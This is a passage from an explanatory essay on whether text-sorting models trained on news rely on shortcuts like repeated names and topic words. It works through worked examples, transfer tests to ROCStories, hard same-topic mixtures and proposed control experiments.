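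On news, the two models' scores on the choice test differ by 4.6 points, but a model can get the higher score without using events. Suppose a third model combines names with a topic word, which both sentences contain in 70% of same-article pairs and 30% of the others. The calculation is the same as for events, so this model also scores 92.1%. If the topic word doesn't help in the stories, the model's score there falls to 50%. A score of 92.1% on news therefore shows that a model uses something besides names, which could be events or a topic word.

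Wang and colleagues' fixed condition is close to a choice test, because only the order of the scores matters at each step. In their dynamic condition, the end marker acts somewhat like a threshold.

### Telling a lost threshold from a lost ability

Researchers usually measure ranking by AUC, which Verma defines as the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. The choice test in the example measures this same probability. On the stories, the names-only model has an AUC of 0.50 and the combined model has an AUC of 0.70.

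Verma's experiments include both faults. When the test articles covered different topics from the training articles, the best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. But the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%, which lowers F1 by itself. When Verma restored the original share, F1 was 0.94, so most of the drop came from the smaller share of fake articles rather than a loss of ability.

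The simple classifier's average precision fell from 0.9995 on familiar topics to 0.9475 on new ones. Average precision also depends on how rare fake articles are, but they were just as rare in the test on later news, where it stayed at 0.9964. DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, did slightly better than the simple classifier on familiar topics but lost 12.9 points on new ones, compared with the simple classifier's 5.2.

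Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. Their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, so changing the threshold could not have helped much. The test was harsh because the statements average 18 words and the training articles 415, but the results show no sign that the classifiers had learned much about truth.

Thresholds shift in current language models too. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on MNLI pairs with all the nouns deleted and measured how much of their above-chance performance the models kept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the pairs without nouns, up from 52% of the intact pairs. By raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. They then subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs before picking the highest. This correction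 cancels a general preference for one answer, and it raised the figure to 49%. In the worked example, the same correction would put the threshold at 20.6% and restore the combined model to 70% on stories.

Recording which wrong answers a model gives is not enough to separate the faults. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a shortcut rate, the share of answers on changed data that match what the shortcut would give. This helps distinguish a model that follows a shortcut from one that is confused. But on the invented stories, the names-only model and the combined model both answer "different" every time, so both have a shortcut rate of 100%.

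Ranking tests have their own problem with names. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) studied whether the probability a language model gives a sentence shows if it is grammatical. They found, in theory and in tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, that comparing probabilities works when the sentences in a pair differ in little besides grammar. No single threshold separates all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones, because probability also depends on what a sentence is about. For example, a model may give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "Cordelia" is a rare name.

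The same could happen with two candidate sentences if only one contains a name. A ranking test is therefore good evidence about events only if the candidates are alike in everything except the events they describe.

### High scores and shortcuts in current models

Larger and newer models still score high in-domain while relying on shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 examples to complete facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. Each domain had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For countries, the sentence linked the place to the answer with the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

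In the main tests, Shaib and colleagues kept the facts and changed the sentences around them. They used the wording from training, replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms, or used a sentence pattern from another domain.

| Model | Own pattern | Own pattern, antonyms | Other domain's pattern | Other domain's pattern, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
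| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Reversing the meaning of the key words made almost no difference, while changing the pattern roughly halved the scores. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. If the models had memorised that Paris goes with France, they would have done well with any pattern, so a remembered link between two names can't explain the results in this case.

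The design probably exaggerates the problem. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that it would not reveal the domain. But "has an association with" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or something else, so the pattern was partly a legitimate clue to what the question meant. The experiment shows that models of this size can learn such a rule from training data that favour it, but not how often ordinary training data favour such a rule.

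*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) used a shortcut that occurs naturally in MNLI's sentence pairs. The first sentence is more likely to imply the second if it contains most of the second's words. Singh turned MNLI into a yes-or-no task and trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on sets of 10,000 pairs. The sets differed in how often word overlap pointed to the right answer.

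When that share was 99%, Llama scored 95.75% on test pairs where overlap always gave the right answer, and 81.05% on a balanced test where overlap did not predict the answer. Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. These figures come from one random seed, though Singh reports the same pattern with three others.

The balanced score of 81% understates the problem, because overlap should still point to the right answer in about half of the balanced pairs. If Llama got 95.75% of those right, it got only about 66% of the others right, since (95.75 + 66.35)/2 = 81.05. The same estimate for Gemma is 71%. Both estimates are above the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had learned more than the shortcut. Singh reports accuracy but not AUC, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy a better threshold would recover.

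When the share was 0%, Llama did 17.1 points worse on the pairs where overlap gave the right answer than on the balanced test. Singh attributes this gap to the balanced test being easier. But at 0%, overlap pointed to the wrong answer in every training pair, so the model may have learned to choose the opposite of what overlap suggested.

Models can use shortcuts without needing them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two language models write new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so that none of the eight models they tested could have seen them. Of these pairs, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the pairs without cues (37–57%), which suggests that they used the cues. But they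 got 93–98% of the intact pairs without cues right. In this they are more like the combined model in the worked example than the names-only one.

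## Trained on news, tested on everyday stories

Wang and colleagues suspected that a model could do well on news by memorising names, so they also tested their best model on short stories about everyday life. Memorising that "Khashoggi" is linked to "Istanbul" would not help a model with a story about two friends playing basketball.

### The stories

The stories come from a corpus called ROCStories, or ROC, which Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. The researchers paid online workers an average of 26 cents to write a five-sentence story about anything they liked. Each story had to have a beginning, an ending and something happening in between, and no sentence could be longer than 70 characters. They defined a story as a set of causally linked events "involving some shared characters". The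 first release had 49,255 stories, and Wang and colleagues used a later version with about 113,000.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues built the corpus partly because earlier programs for learning about events had trained mainly on news, and so had learned little about everyday life. This complicates using the corpus to test a model trained on news, which may do badly on the stories either because it relied on names or because newspapers rarely report the kinds of events the stories describe.

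The two corpora also differ in form:

| | NYT | ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1.14 million | 113,000 |
| Words per text | 189.5 | 46.5 |
| Sentences per text | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Words per sentence | 19.9 | 9.3 |
| Distinct words | 50,000 | 39,954 |

The NYT and ROC vocabularies share 27,795 distinct words, about 70% of the ROC vocabulary. The other 30% probably makes up much less of the running text, because this count gives rare words the same weight as common ones. Some of those words may also occur in NYT, since Wang and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent of its more than 100,000 distinct words.

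### The results

Wang and colleagues mixed the stories in the same three ways as the news articles, to make ROC-w18, ROC-rand and ROC-4. They trained their full model on news mixtures and tested it on story mixtures of the matching design. For comparison, they trained the same model on stories. These are the F1 scores, along with the news scores from the earlier experiment:

| Design | Trained and tested on news | Trained and tested on stories | Trained on news, tested on stories |
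|---|---|---|---|
| w18 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| rand | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues call the news-trained model's results on stories "fairly strong" and conclude that the model captures information beyond surface cues. They don't compare the scores with chance, but for ROC-w18 this is easy to do. Each mixture has two stories and therefore ten sentences. One is the query, and four of the other nine belong with it, so random selection would score 4/9, or about 0.44. The share of the advantage over chance that survives the change of corpus is then

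$$\frac{0.85 - 0.44}{0.95 - 0.44} \approx 0.80$$

The other two designs have at least 20 sentences per mixture, so chance is at most 4/19 ≈ 0.21. By the same calculation, the news-trained model keeps between 87% and 92% of the advantage in these designs.

The news-trained model looks worse when we count errors. The program selects four sentences per ROC-w18 mixture. On average, the story-trained model gets 0.2 of them wrong and the news-trained model gets 0.6 wrong, three times as many. So most of what the model learned from news carries over to stories, but a user who replaced the story-trained model with the news-trained one would notice the difference.

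Training on stories gives a ceiling for the test. Without it, nobody could tell whether 0.85 was low because the model had trained on the wrong corpus or because the stories were hard to separate. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that researchers should report two drops for this reason. The source drop compares the score in the new domain with the same model's score in its old domain. The target drop compares it with the score of a model trained in the new domain:

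$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

$S$ is the source domain (news) and $T$ is the target domain (stories). In each pair of letters, the first is the training data and the second is the test data. Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that a large source drop often just meant that the new domain was harder.

In this experiment, the stories were easier than the news. The source drops are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, while the target drops are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09. On the hardest design, a researcher who looked only at the source drop would think the model had lost almost nothing.

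The ceiling may partly reflect shortcuts too. A model trained on stories can learn habits particular to their writers, such as how they introduce characters. Some of the 0.10 gap between the two models may therefore come from cues unrelated to events, and a perfect model of event compatibility might not reach 0.95.

### What a score of 0.85 rules out

If the model had relied only on memorised links between names in the news, it would have scored about 0.44 on ROC-w18. The experiment rules out that explanation, but the model could still be using names in a simpler way, by matching a name in one sentence with the same name in another. Such matching requires no knowledge of who anybody is, and it works on any text whose characters keep their names.

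Two of the sample stories that Mostafazadeh and colleagues showed their workers illustrate how far such matching can go. In one, the Smith family spends every summer at a beach house until a hurricane destroys it. Four of the five sentences contain the words "beach house", and the other mentions only a bad hurricane. In the second, Bill challenges Sam to a basketball game, and Sam practises hard and wins.

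Suppose we shuffle these two stories together and use the first sentence about the Smiths as the query. A program that only matches names and other content words finds three of the four right sentences through "beach house". It then has to guess among the six that remain, so its expected score is

$$\frac{3 + 1/6}{4} \approx 0.79$$

If the query is the first sentence about Bill, the program finds the last sentence of that story because it repeats his name. That sentence also contains "Sam", which the program uses to find the other three, so it scores 1. The average for the two queries is 0.90, which is higher than the news-trained model's 0.85 on ROC-w18. These two sample stories show that a score of 0.85 doesn't require any understanding of events, but they are too few to show how common this is in the whole corpus.

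Topic is another possible explanation. The workers chose their own subjects, so two random stories are seldom about the same thing. A side result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they increased the number of complete texts in each mixture from two to four, replacing random sentences, the score of a model trained and tested on news fell from 0.93 to 0.84. On stories, the score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The extra stories seem to have been easy to tell apart from the others.

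The model also started with a lot of information about topics. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) describes how ELMo adjusts each word's vector to the sentence, so the vector for "game" can contain information about "basketball" when both words appear together. According to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), ELMo had already trained on nearly 30 million pieces of text. Training on news mixtures might have added little more than the rule that sentences with similar vectors belong together, and that rule would work on stories too.

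Writing style probably matters less, though it can't be ruled out. The most productive worker wrote about 6% of the stories submitted for the first release, so more than nine in ten random pairs of stories came from different writers. To use style, a news-trained model would have had to learn from journalists' writing which differences in style matter, and then apply this to sentences of about nine words.

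Wang and colleagues could have measured how well such cues work on their own by running simple methods on the stories. They report random selection, averaged word vectors and the adapted 2018 model for news but not for ROC, and they don't report results for the stories with names removed. The experiment has an upper baseline, but its only lower one is chance, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.44 and 0.85 requires more than matching words.

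### Later transfers from news to stories

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this experiment with a newer model. The closest later work is *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021), which trained models to tell Wall Street Journal articles from copies with shuffled sentences. It then tested them on the Story Cloze Test, in which a model chooses between a plausible and an implausible ending to a short story. Random guessing gets 50% on both tasks.

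| Model | News | Story endings |
|---|---|---|
| Older model with GloVe vectors | 90.4% | 51.8% |
| Older model with ELMo vectors | 94.1% | 49.4% |
| XLNet, only the final layer trained | 71.7% | 51.7% |
| XLNet, fully trained | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| XLNet, best version | 98.6% | 74.6% |

The second row is the most relevant to Wang and colleagues' experiment, because that model also combined ELMo vectors with training on news. On stories, it did no better than guessing. One likely reason for the difference is that both endings follow the same four sentences, so a general sense of topic doesn't help much. But the model may have failed because it was trained to recognise the right order of sentences, not whether sentences came from the same text. A bad threshold can't explain the failure, because the model only had to give the better ending a higher score.

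Jwalapuram and colleagues also trained XLNet to tell an intact CNN article from a copy containing a sentence from another article, a task more like Wang and colleagues'. This version chose the right story ending 71.8% of the time. So a model can learn something from news that helps it with stories, even when both endings continue the same story.

XLNet's success is hard to attribute to the news training, though. According to Shen and colleagues, its original training data included a large collection of books as well as Wikipedia, news and web pages. XLNet may have learned from the books how stories usually unfold, and the news training may only have taught it to use that knowledge. When only the final layer was trainable, XLNet scored about the same as guessing, so any such knowledge was not available without further training.

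Current language models make this problem worse, since their training data usually include text of every common kind. Stories are out-of-domain for them only relative to the last stage of training or the examples in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that large models given a few examples usually lost less performance when the domain changed than smaller models trained on thousands, though the smaller models did better in their own domain. Rerunning the test with a current model would therefore show how it uses a few news examples, rather than what a model can learn about events from news alone.

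### Why the score fell

The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 is as hard to interpret as the high score. The model may have lost some memorised names, but there are several other possible explanations.

Length is one difference between the articles and the stories. The model trained on articles with about ten sentences of 20 words each, but was tested on stories half as long, with sentences less than half as long. Shorter sentences give it fewer words to compare. In the fixed condition, the program at least receives the number of sentences to select. Wang and colleagues don't report the dynamic condition for this transfer, and a model that has learned when to stop on articles might well stop too late on stories.

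Unfamiliar events are a stronger explanation for the lower score than unfamiliar words, because ELMo builds its vectors from characters and can represent a word that never occurred in training. A model could have learned that arrests lead to trials but not that practising leads to winning a friendly game. That gap in its knowledge of events would lower the score even if the model had never used a name.

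A drop of 0.10, or ten points, is probably not due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't give a range across training runs, but Jwalapuram and colleagues report that the ELMo-based model's score varied over five runs by about 0.3 points on news and 1.8 points on stories. A difference of two or three points on stories would therefore mean little, but ten points is well beyond that variation.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a way to separate some of these causes. In its main example, a model learns from West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may drop because Maryland has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, because similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because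 Maryland has kinds of people who rarely appear in the West Virginia data.

To tell these apart, Cai and colleagues compare the model's errors on people who are common in both states. This wouldn't work directly for news and stories, because few mixtures look alike in both. But their method also accepts a simpler description $Z$ of each example, such as whether the right sentence shares a name with the query. If $R_P(Z)$ is the error rate on news for a given description, $R_Q(Z)$ the error rate on stories, and $S$ a blend of the two corpora that favours descriptions common in both, the rise in errors is

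$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{from news to blend}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{same descriptions, new corpus}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{from blend to stories}}$$

Here is an invented example that produces the real overall error rates for the w18 design, 7% on news and 15% on stories:

| | Share of news | Error on news | Share of stories | Error on stories |
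|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared name | 80% | 4% | 50% | 6% |
| No shared name | 20% | 19% | 50% | 24% |

With Cai and colleagues' weighting, 68% of cases in the blend have a shared name. The three terms are about 1.8, 3.0 and 3.3 percentage points. The first and third, which total roughly 5 points, arise because shared names are rarer in the stories. The second arises because the model does worse on stories even when the names help equally, which could be due to length, style or unfamiliar events. Wang and colleagues' published scores aren't enough for this calculation, but their model's individual decisions would be.

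*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies this kind of diagnosis to a model that detects toxic online comments and does worse on a new set of them. Statistical tests found evidence that a change in the comments themselves had lowered accuracy for some group of them, but no evidence that a change in what counts as toxic had done so. The comments in that group were more often about politics, society, race and identity, so a change of subject may be enough to lower a score.

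### When a different corpus misses a shortcut

A different corpus can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. If names recur in stories as they do in news, a model that matches names will pass both tests. Research from 2025 suggests that out-of-domain tests often have this weakness.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They ranked the models by their scores on five other collections, and also by how little each model relied on five known shortcuts. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and recorded how much accuracy a model lost on the second group.

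They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking from the ordinary in-domain test agreed fairly well with the ranking by shortcuts (0.70). Three of the other collections did slightly better (0.75 to just over 0.8), but the remaining two, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, reached only 0.25 and 0.09. A researcher who picked a model by its score on either of these two would have learned less about shortcuts than by testing on more SQuAD questions. For a shortcut based on matching entities, none of the collections did much better than the in-domain test (0.54 at most, against 0.49).

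One reason is that the collections share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on SearchQA and TriviaQA, the models relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best collection for exposing shortcuts. Knowing that a corpus comes from a different source is therefore not enough to tell how good a test it makes.

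Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a check that uses many models. If a shortcut helps some models in their own domain but harms them in a new one, the models that score best in the first domain should not also score best in the second. On most popular benchmarks the same models do score best in both, so the researchers conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts. This check isn't possible for Wang and colleagues' experiment because they tested only their full model on stories. Story scores for the two simpler versions would show whether the gains from the insertion step and the relation network on news carry over.

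An average can also hide a failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested 710 language models on toxic comments. Over the whole out-of-domain set of 52,823 comments, models that did better in-domain also did better out-of-domain. But a search found about 25,000 comments on which models that did better in-domain did worse. Searching for such a pattern makes it more likely to turn up by chance, so they confirmed the reversal on models that the search had not used. Random subsets of the comments did not show the reversal.

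Something similar could be behind the average of 0.85 on ROC-w18. A model might find nearly all the sentences that mention the beach house but miss most sentences like the one about the hurricane.

### Controls that would settle the question

The cheapest control needs no new training. Wang and colleagues' program produces a decision for every sentence, so a researcher could score separately the sentences that share a name or another content word with the query and those that don't. If the news-trained model also did well on the second group, matching words could not be the explanation, although similar topics still could. Other controls would deal with the remaining explanations:

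| Control | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Train a bag-of-words model on news and test it on stories | How far vocabulary goes without word order |
| Replace every name in the stories with "someone" | How much the model needs repeated names |
| Mix stories about the same subject | How much it needs differences in topic |
| Train on news cut to five short sentences | How much of the drop comes from length |
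| Report the dynamic condition | Whether the model can still tell when to stop |
| Repeat the training several times | How much the scores vary by chance |
| Train on stories and test on news | How well a model does on news without having learned its names |

The last control would be especially informative because a model trained on stories can't have memorised who appears with whom in the news, apart from what is in the ELMo vectors. If it scored close to 0.93 on NYT-w18, memorised names would hardly be necessary for a high score on news. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model would also face longer texts and unfamiliar events.

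Shen and colleagues ran their intruder-sentence experiment in both directions between Wikipedia and CNN news. Training on the other corpus lowered their best model's F1 from 71.5% to 33.2% on Wikipedia, but only from 95.9% to 86.7% on CNN. A researcher who trained only on Wikipedia would have seen F1 rise from 71.5% to 86.7% when the model was tested on news, and might have concluded that it had learned a general skill.

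Part of the loss from news to Wikipedia may be due to decision thresholds. Jwalapuram and colleagues used the same data but had the model choose between an intact text and one with an intruder. XLNet chose correctly on Wikipedia 73.5% of the time after training on news and 82.0% after training on Wikipedia, a much smaller difference. This task is easier because the model doesn't have to locate the intruder.

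None of these controls would be enough alone. A model that does well without names may still be matching topics, and one that does well on stories about the same subject may still be following a character's name from sentence to sentence. The strongest evidence for event compatibility would come from a news-trained model clearly beating a trained bag-of-words model on stories that share a subject and contain no names.

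## Tests in which both texts share a topic or the same people

A name helps to sort a mixture of two texts only if one text uses it and the other doesn't. If both articles are about Al Gore and George W. Bush, two sentences that mention Gore could easily come from different articles. A researcher can therefore make names useless by pairing texts that share names and topic words, without having to find a corpus that has no names.

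The choice test from the invented example shows how this affects a model. In ordinary news, the right candidate shared a name with its partner in 80% of cases and the wrong candidate in 5%. Suppose both now do so in 80% of cases, while fitting events are as informative as before. Names then favour the right candidate in 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% of choices and the wrong one in another 16%, so the names-only model is right half the time. The combined model still trusts names more than events, as it learned to do on ordinary news. It turns to events only in the remaining 68% of choices, where it is right 70% of the time:

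$$0.16 + 0.68 \times 0.70 = 0.636$$

A model that used only events would score 0.70. The combined model scores 6.4 points lower because names sometimes lead it to the wrong answer, but it still beats guessing, which a model that used only names could not do.

### Topic similarity and the hard mixtures

In 2018, Wang and colleagues measured how much two texts have in common by their topic similarity. A program averages the vectors of all the words in each text and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

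$$\cos(d) = \frac{g(\omega_1) \cdot g(\omega_2)}{\lVert g(\omega_1) \rVert \, \lVert g(\omega_2) \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the mixture, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are its two texts, and $g$ gives a text's average word vector. Suppose each word vector had only two numbers, the first high for political words and the second high for sporting words. A political article with the average (4, 1) and a match report with (1, 4) would have a similarity of 8/17 ≈ 0.47. A second political article with (3, 1) would have a similarity of more than 0.99 with the first.

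The average is 0.33 for NYT mixtures and 0.35 for WIKI mixtures. NYT-HARD consists of the 1,000 NYT mixtures with the highest values, which average 0.56. It is used only for testing, on models trained on ordinary NYT mixtures. For WIKI-HARD, Wang and colleagues paired articles from the same Wikipedia category, using only categories with "conflict" or "war" in their names. This gave 50,374 mixtures with an average of 0.64. The models tested on WIKI-HARD, by contrast, were trained on part of it as well as on WIKI.

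Topic similarity treats names like any other words, so two texts can score high without sharing a name. One WIKI-HARD mixture combines the biographies of Randle and Martins, two Nigerians from the same period. Each surname belongs to only one of the articles, so a program that matches surnames can still sort the sentences that contain one. The NYT-HARD articles about Gore and Bush, however, share names as well as a topic. Judging by these examples, WIKI-HARD mainly removes topic words as a clue, and only some hard mixtures remove names too.

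All the methods that try to separate the sentences did much worse on the hard sets:

| Method | NYT-HARD | Change from NYT | WIKI-HARD | Change from WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 52.5% | −0.2 | 51.2% | +0.3 |
| Averaged word vectors, no task training | 59.8% | −16.6 | 60.4% | −14.5 |
| Basic pair classifier | 55.3% | −23.2 | 59.8% | −16.4 |
| with mutual attention | 56.7% | −24.1 | 61.3% | −17.5 |
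| with context reader | 63.8% | −18.8 | 63.7% | −15.2 |
| with both | 68.0% | −16.9 | 66.6% | −15.2 |

The best model fell from 84.9% to 68.0% on news and from 81.8% to 66.6% on Wikipedia. Tossing a coin for every sentence scores about 60%, so the lower scores were only 7 or 8 points better than guessing.

On NYT-HARD, the basic classifier did worse than random guessing. This can happen because a model that relies on differences in vocabulary may put nearly every sentence in one group when all the sentences look alike, and doing so scores only a little above 52.5%. The classifier also did worse than the averaged word vectors, which had no training on the task, so what it had learned from ordinary news mixtures apparently did not help here.

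The context reader, which lets the model use words that separate the two articles in a mixture, added 8.5 points to the basic classifier on NYT-HARD, twice as much as on NYT. In a mixture about a Japanese video game company and American cars, the model with both additions gave high weights to the name "sega group" and the topic phrase "family station wagon". In this case, the model seems to have improved by using better lexical cues.

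Within the ordinary sets, accuracy also fell as topic similarity rose. On WIKI, the rank correlation was −0.43 for the basic classifier and −0.25 for the full model, close to the figures for NYT. The context reader alone weakened the correlation to −0.30 on WIKI and −0.31 on NYT, while mutual attention alone hardly changed it. Because the similarity measure doesn't separate names from topic words, these correlations can't separate their effects.

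### Are event tuples more robust?

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model event tuples instead of sentences. A tuple lists a verb with its subject, its object and any prepositional phrases. For example, "Russian federal troops entered Chechnya and ended its independence" becomes roughly (enter, troops, Chechnya) and (end, troops, independence).

The best event model scored 70.2% on NYT and 61.4% on NYT-HARD. It lost 8.8 points, compared with 16.9 for the best sentence model, and Wang and colleagues see this as initial evidence that events make a model more robust to overlapping vocabulary. But the event model had less to lose. Putting everything in one group scores about 52.6% on either set, so the shares of each model's margin that survive are

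$$\text{sentences: } \frac{68.0 - 52.6}{84.9 - 52.6} \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{events: } \frac{61.4 - 52.6}{70.2 - 52.6} = 0.50$$

Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, which assumes the same baseline for tuples and sentences. By this measure, the two models are about equally robust. With a baseline of the 60% that a coin toss would score, the sentence model keeps about a third of its margin over the baseline and the event model about a seventh.

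The best event model also had extra pretraining on events that occur together, which the sentence model lacked. Without that pretraining, the event model's score fell from 66.8% to 59.1%, and its margin over 52.6% shrank from 14.2 to 6.5 percentage points.

Tuples keep names. "Chechnya" is still there as the object of "enter", and a model can match it with "Chechnya" in another tuple. But tuples lose much of the other information. For instance, the program that extracts them doesn't treat "be" as an event, so a sentence saying only that someone was a doctor produces no tuple.

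### When the right answer is unclear

Low scores on the hard sets are partly due to the mixtures themselves. Wang and colleagues inspected 20 mixtures from each set and judged that people could not separate 10 of the NYT-HARD mixtures and 3 of the WIKI-HARD mixtures.

The Gore and Bush mixture is one of the impossible ones. Both articles cover the candidates' dispute over energy policy, and both report that Bush dismissed the release of oil from the government's reserve as a political ploy. The sentences about this fit together well in one account. A model that judged event compatibility correctly would put them in the same group, and the test would count this as an error because they come from different articles. The source article is a reasonable stand-in for a scenario when two articles cover different events, but it gets worse as the articles become more alike.

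Suppose half of NYT-HARD is impossible and any method scores 60% on that half by guessing. A perfect method would then average 80%, and the best model, which scored 68% overall, would have scored 76% on the solvable half. These figures are rough because 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 27% to 73%.

WIKI-HARD has fewer impossible mixtures, and Wang and colleagues thought world knowledge and inference would help with 9 of the 20 mixtures they inspected. In the biographies, one sentence says that "he" enrolled at a high school in 1913. Randle was born in 1855 and would have been 58, so this is probably about Martins. Another says that "he" worked as a wrestler, which suits Martins, who took jobs in the theatre, better than Randle, who was a doctor. A model that assigns these sentences to the right man has done what the test is meant to check, because the pronouns give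 it no name to match.

In the sentence about "Commander Kamal", by contrast, the name itself is the clue. Knowing that the name is probably Afghan is useful and legitimate knowledge, because it also helps with commanders the model has never read about, whereas a memorised link between one man and one battle does not. But it isn't knowledge about which events fit together, and a correct answer doesn't show which of these kinds of knowledge the model used.

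### Rival accounts of one event

Human100 is the set of 100 hand-assembled mixtures that Wang and colleagues used in 2019. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a question about a news topic and two mutually exclusive answers. One question was why flight MH-17 crashed over Ukraine in 2014, and the answers were a bomb on board and a missile. Local annotators then searched the web and put together four sentences supporting each answer. They could edit the style of a sentence if they found nothing suitable.

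The average topic similarity is about 0.8, higher than in either of the 2018 sets. Both accounts of the crash mention MH-17, Russia and missiles, so these words hardly help tell the two apart. Some lexical cues remain, though, because two sentences of the bomb account mention the CIA and the other two are about the same audio recording.

The full model scored 0.70 on Human100 when trained on NYT-4, 0.65 when trained on NYT-w18 and 0.60 when trained on NYT-rand. The NYT-4 version had the lowest score on news, although the news scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. A researcher who chose the version with the highest news score would have missed the best one for rival accounts.

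Wang and colleagues then trained the model on news and ROC stories together, which raised its score on Human100 from 0.70 to 0.74. The stories may have taught it about more kinds of events, or the variety may have made names in the news articles less useful during training. The gain could also be luck. The model selects three sentences per mixture, so with one query for each of the 100 mixtures, it got 12 more right out of 300. If the selections were independent, the margin of error for a score of 0.74 would be about 0.05.

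To find out how much the rival account contributed to the difficulty, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a random news text. This lowered the topic similarity from 0.8 to 0.45:

| Method | Rival account | Unrelated news text |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Adapted 2018 model | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Full model, joint training | 0.74 | 0.90 |
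| People | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The rival account lowers the model's score by 0.16 and people's by 0.15. Since people who understand the events show a similar drop, the model's drop alone doesn't show that it relies on a shortcut. One reason both scores fall is that some pairs of accounts don't really conflict. For example, one pair consists of two points that Donald Trump made in the same speech, and a sentence could easily fit both.

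The model falls further behind people when the accounts are rivals. Its improvement over chance is 87% of people's when the other text is unrelated and 75% when it is a rival account. Three of the seven remaining sentences are correct, so random selection should score about 0.43 on Human100 instead of the reported 0.50, which would raise the 75% to 79%. The gap between people and the model is also uncertain because people tried only 30 of the mixtures.

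The model made one of its errors on the query "Trump says that Russia is the sole party to be blamed", about the collapse of an arms treaty. In the target account, the White House says that Moscow is violating the treaty, and the Secretary of State suspends it. In the rival account, Russia blames the Trump administration. The model selected the sentence in which Russians accuse the administration of wrongdoing, which Wang and colleagues describe as directly contradicting the target.

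A human annotator also chose a wrong sentence, but a more reasonable one. It came from the rival account, but it described the latest step in the administration's abandonment of diplomatic tools, and that can follow the suspension of a treaty without contradiction.

The model's choice shares "Trump" with the query and has "Russians" where the query has "Russia", so matching names would explain it. A crude match between events would explain it equally well, because "accuse" also fits with "blame". The model missed who blames whom. Compatibility depends on the participants' roles rather than their particular names. If we called the two sides Smith and Jones throughout, the sentences would still blame opposite sides. Wang and colleagues chose this single example to make a point, and they don't say how many of the model's errors were of this type.

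### Conflicting accounts and current models

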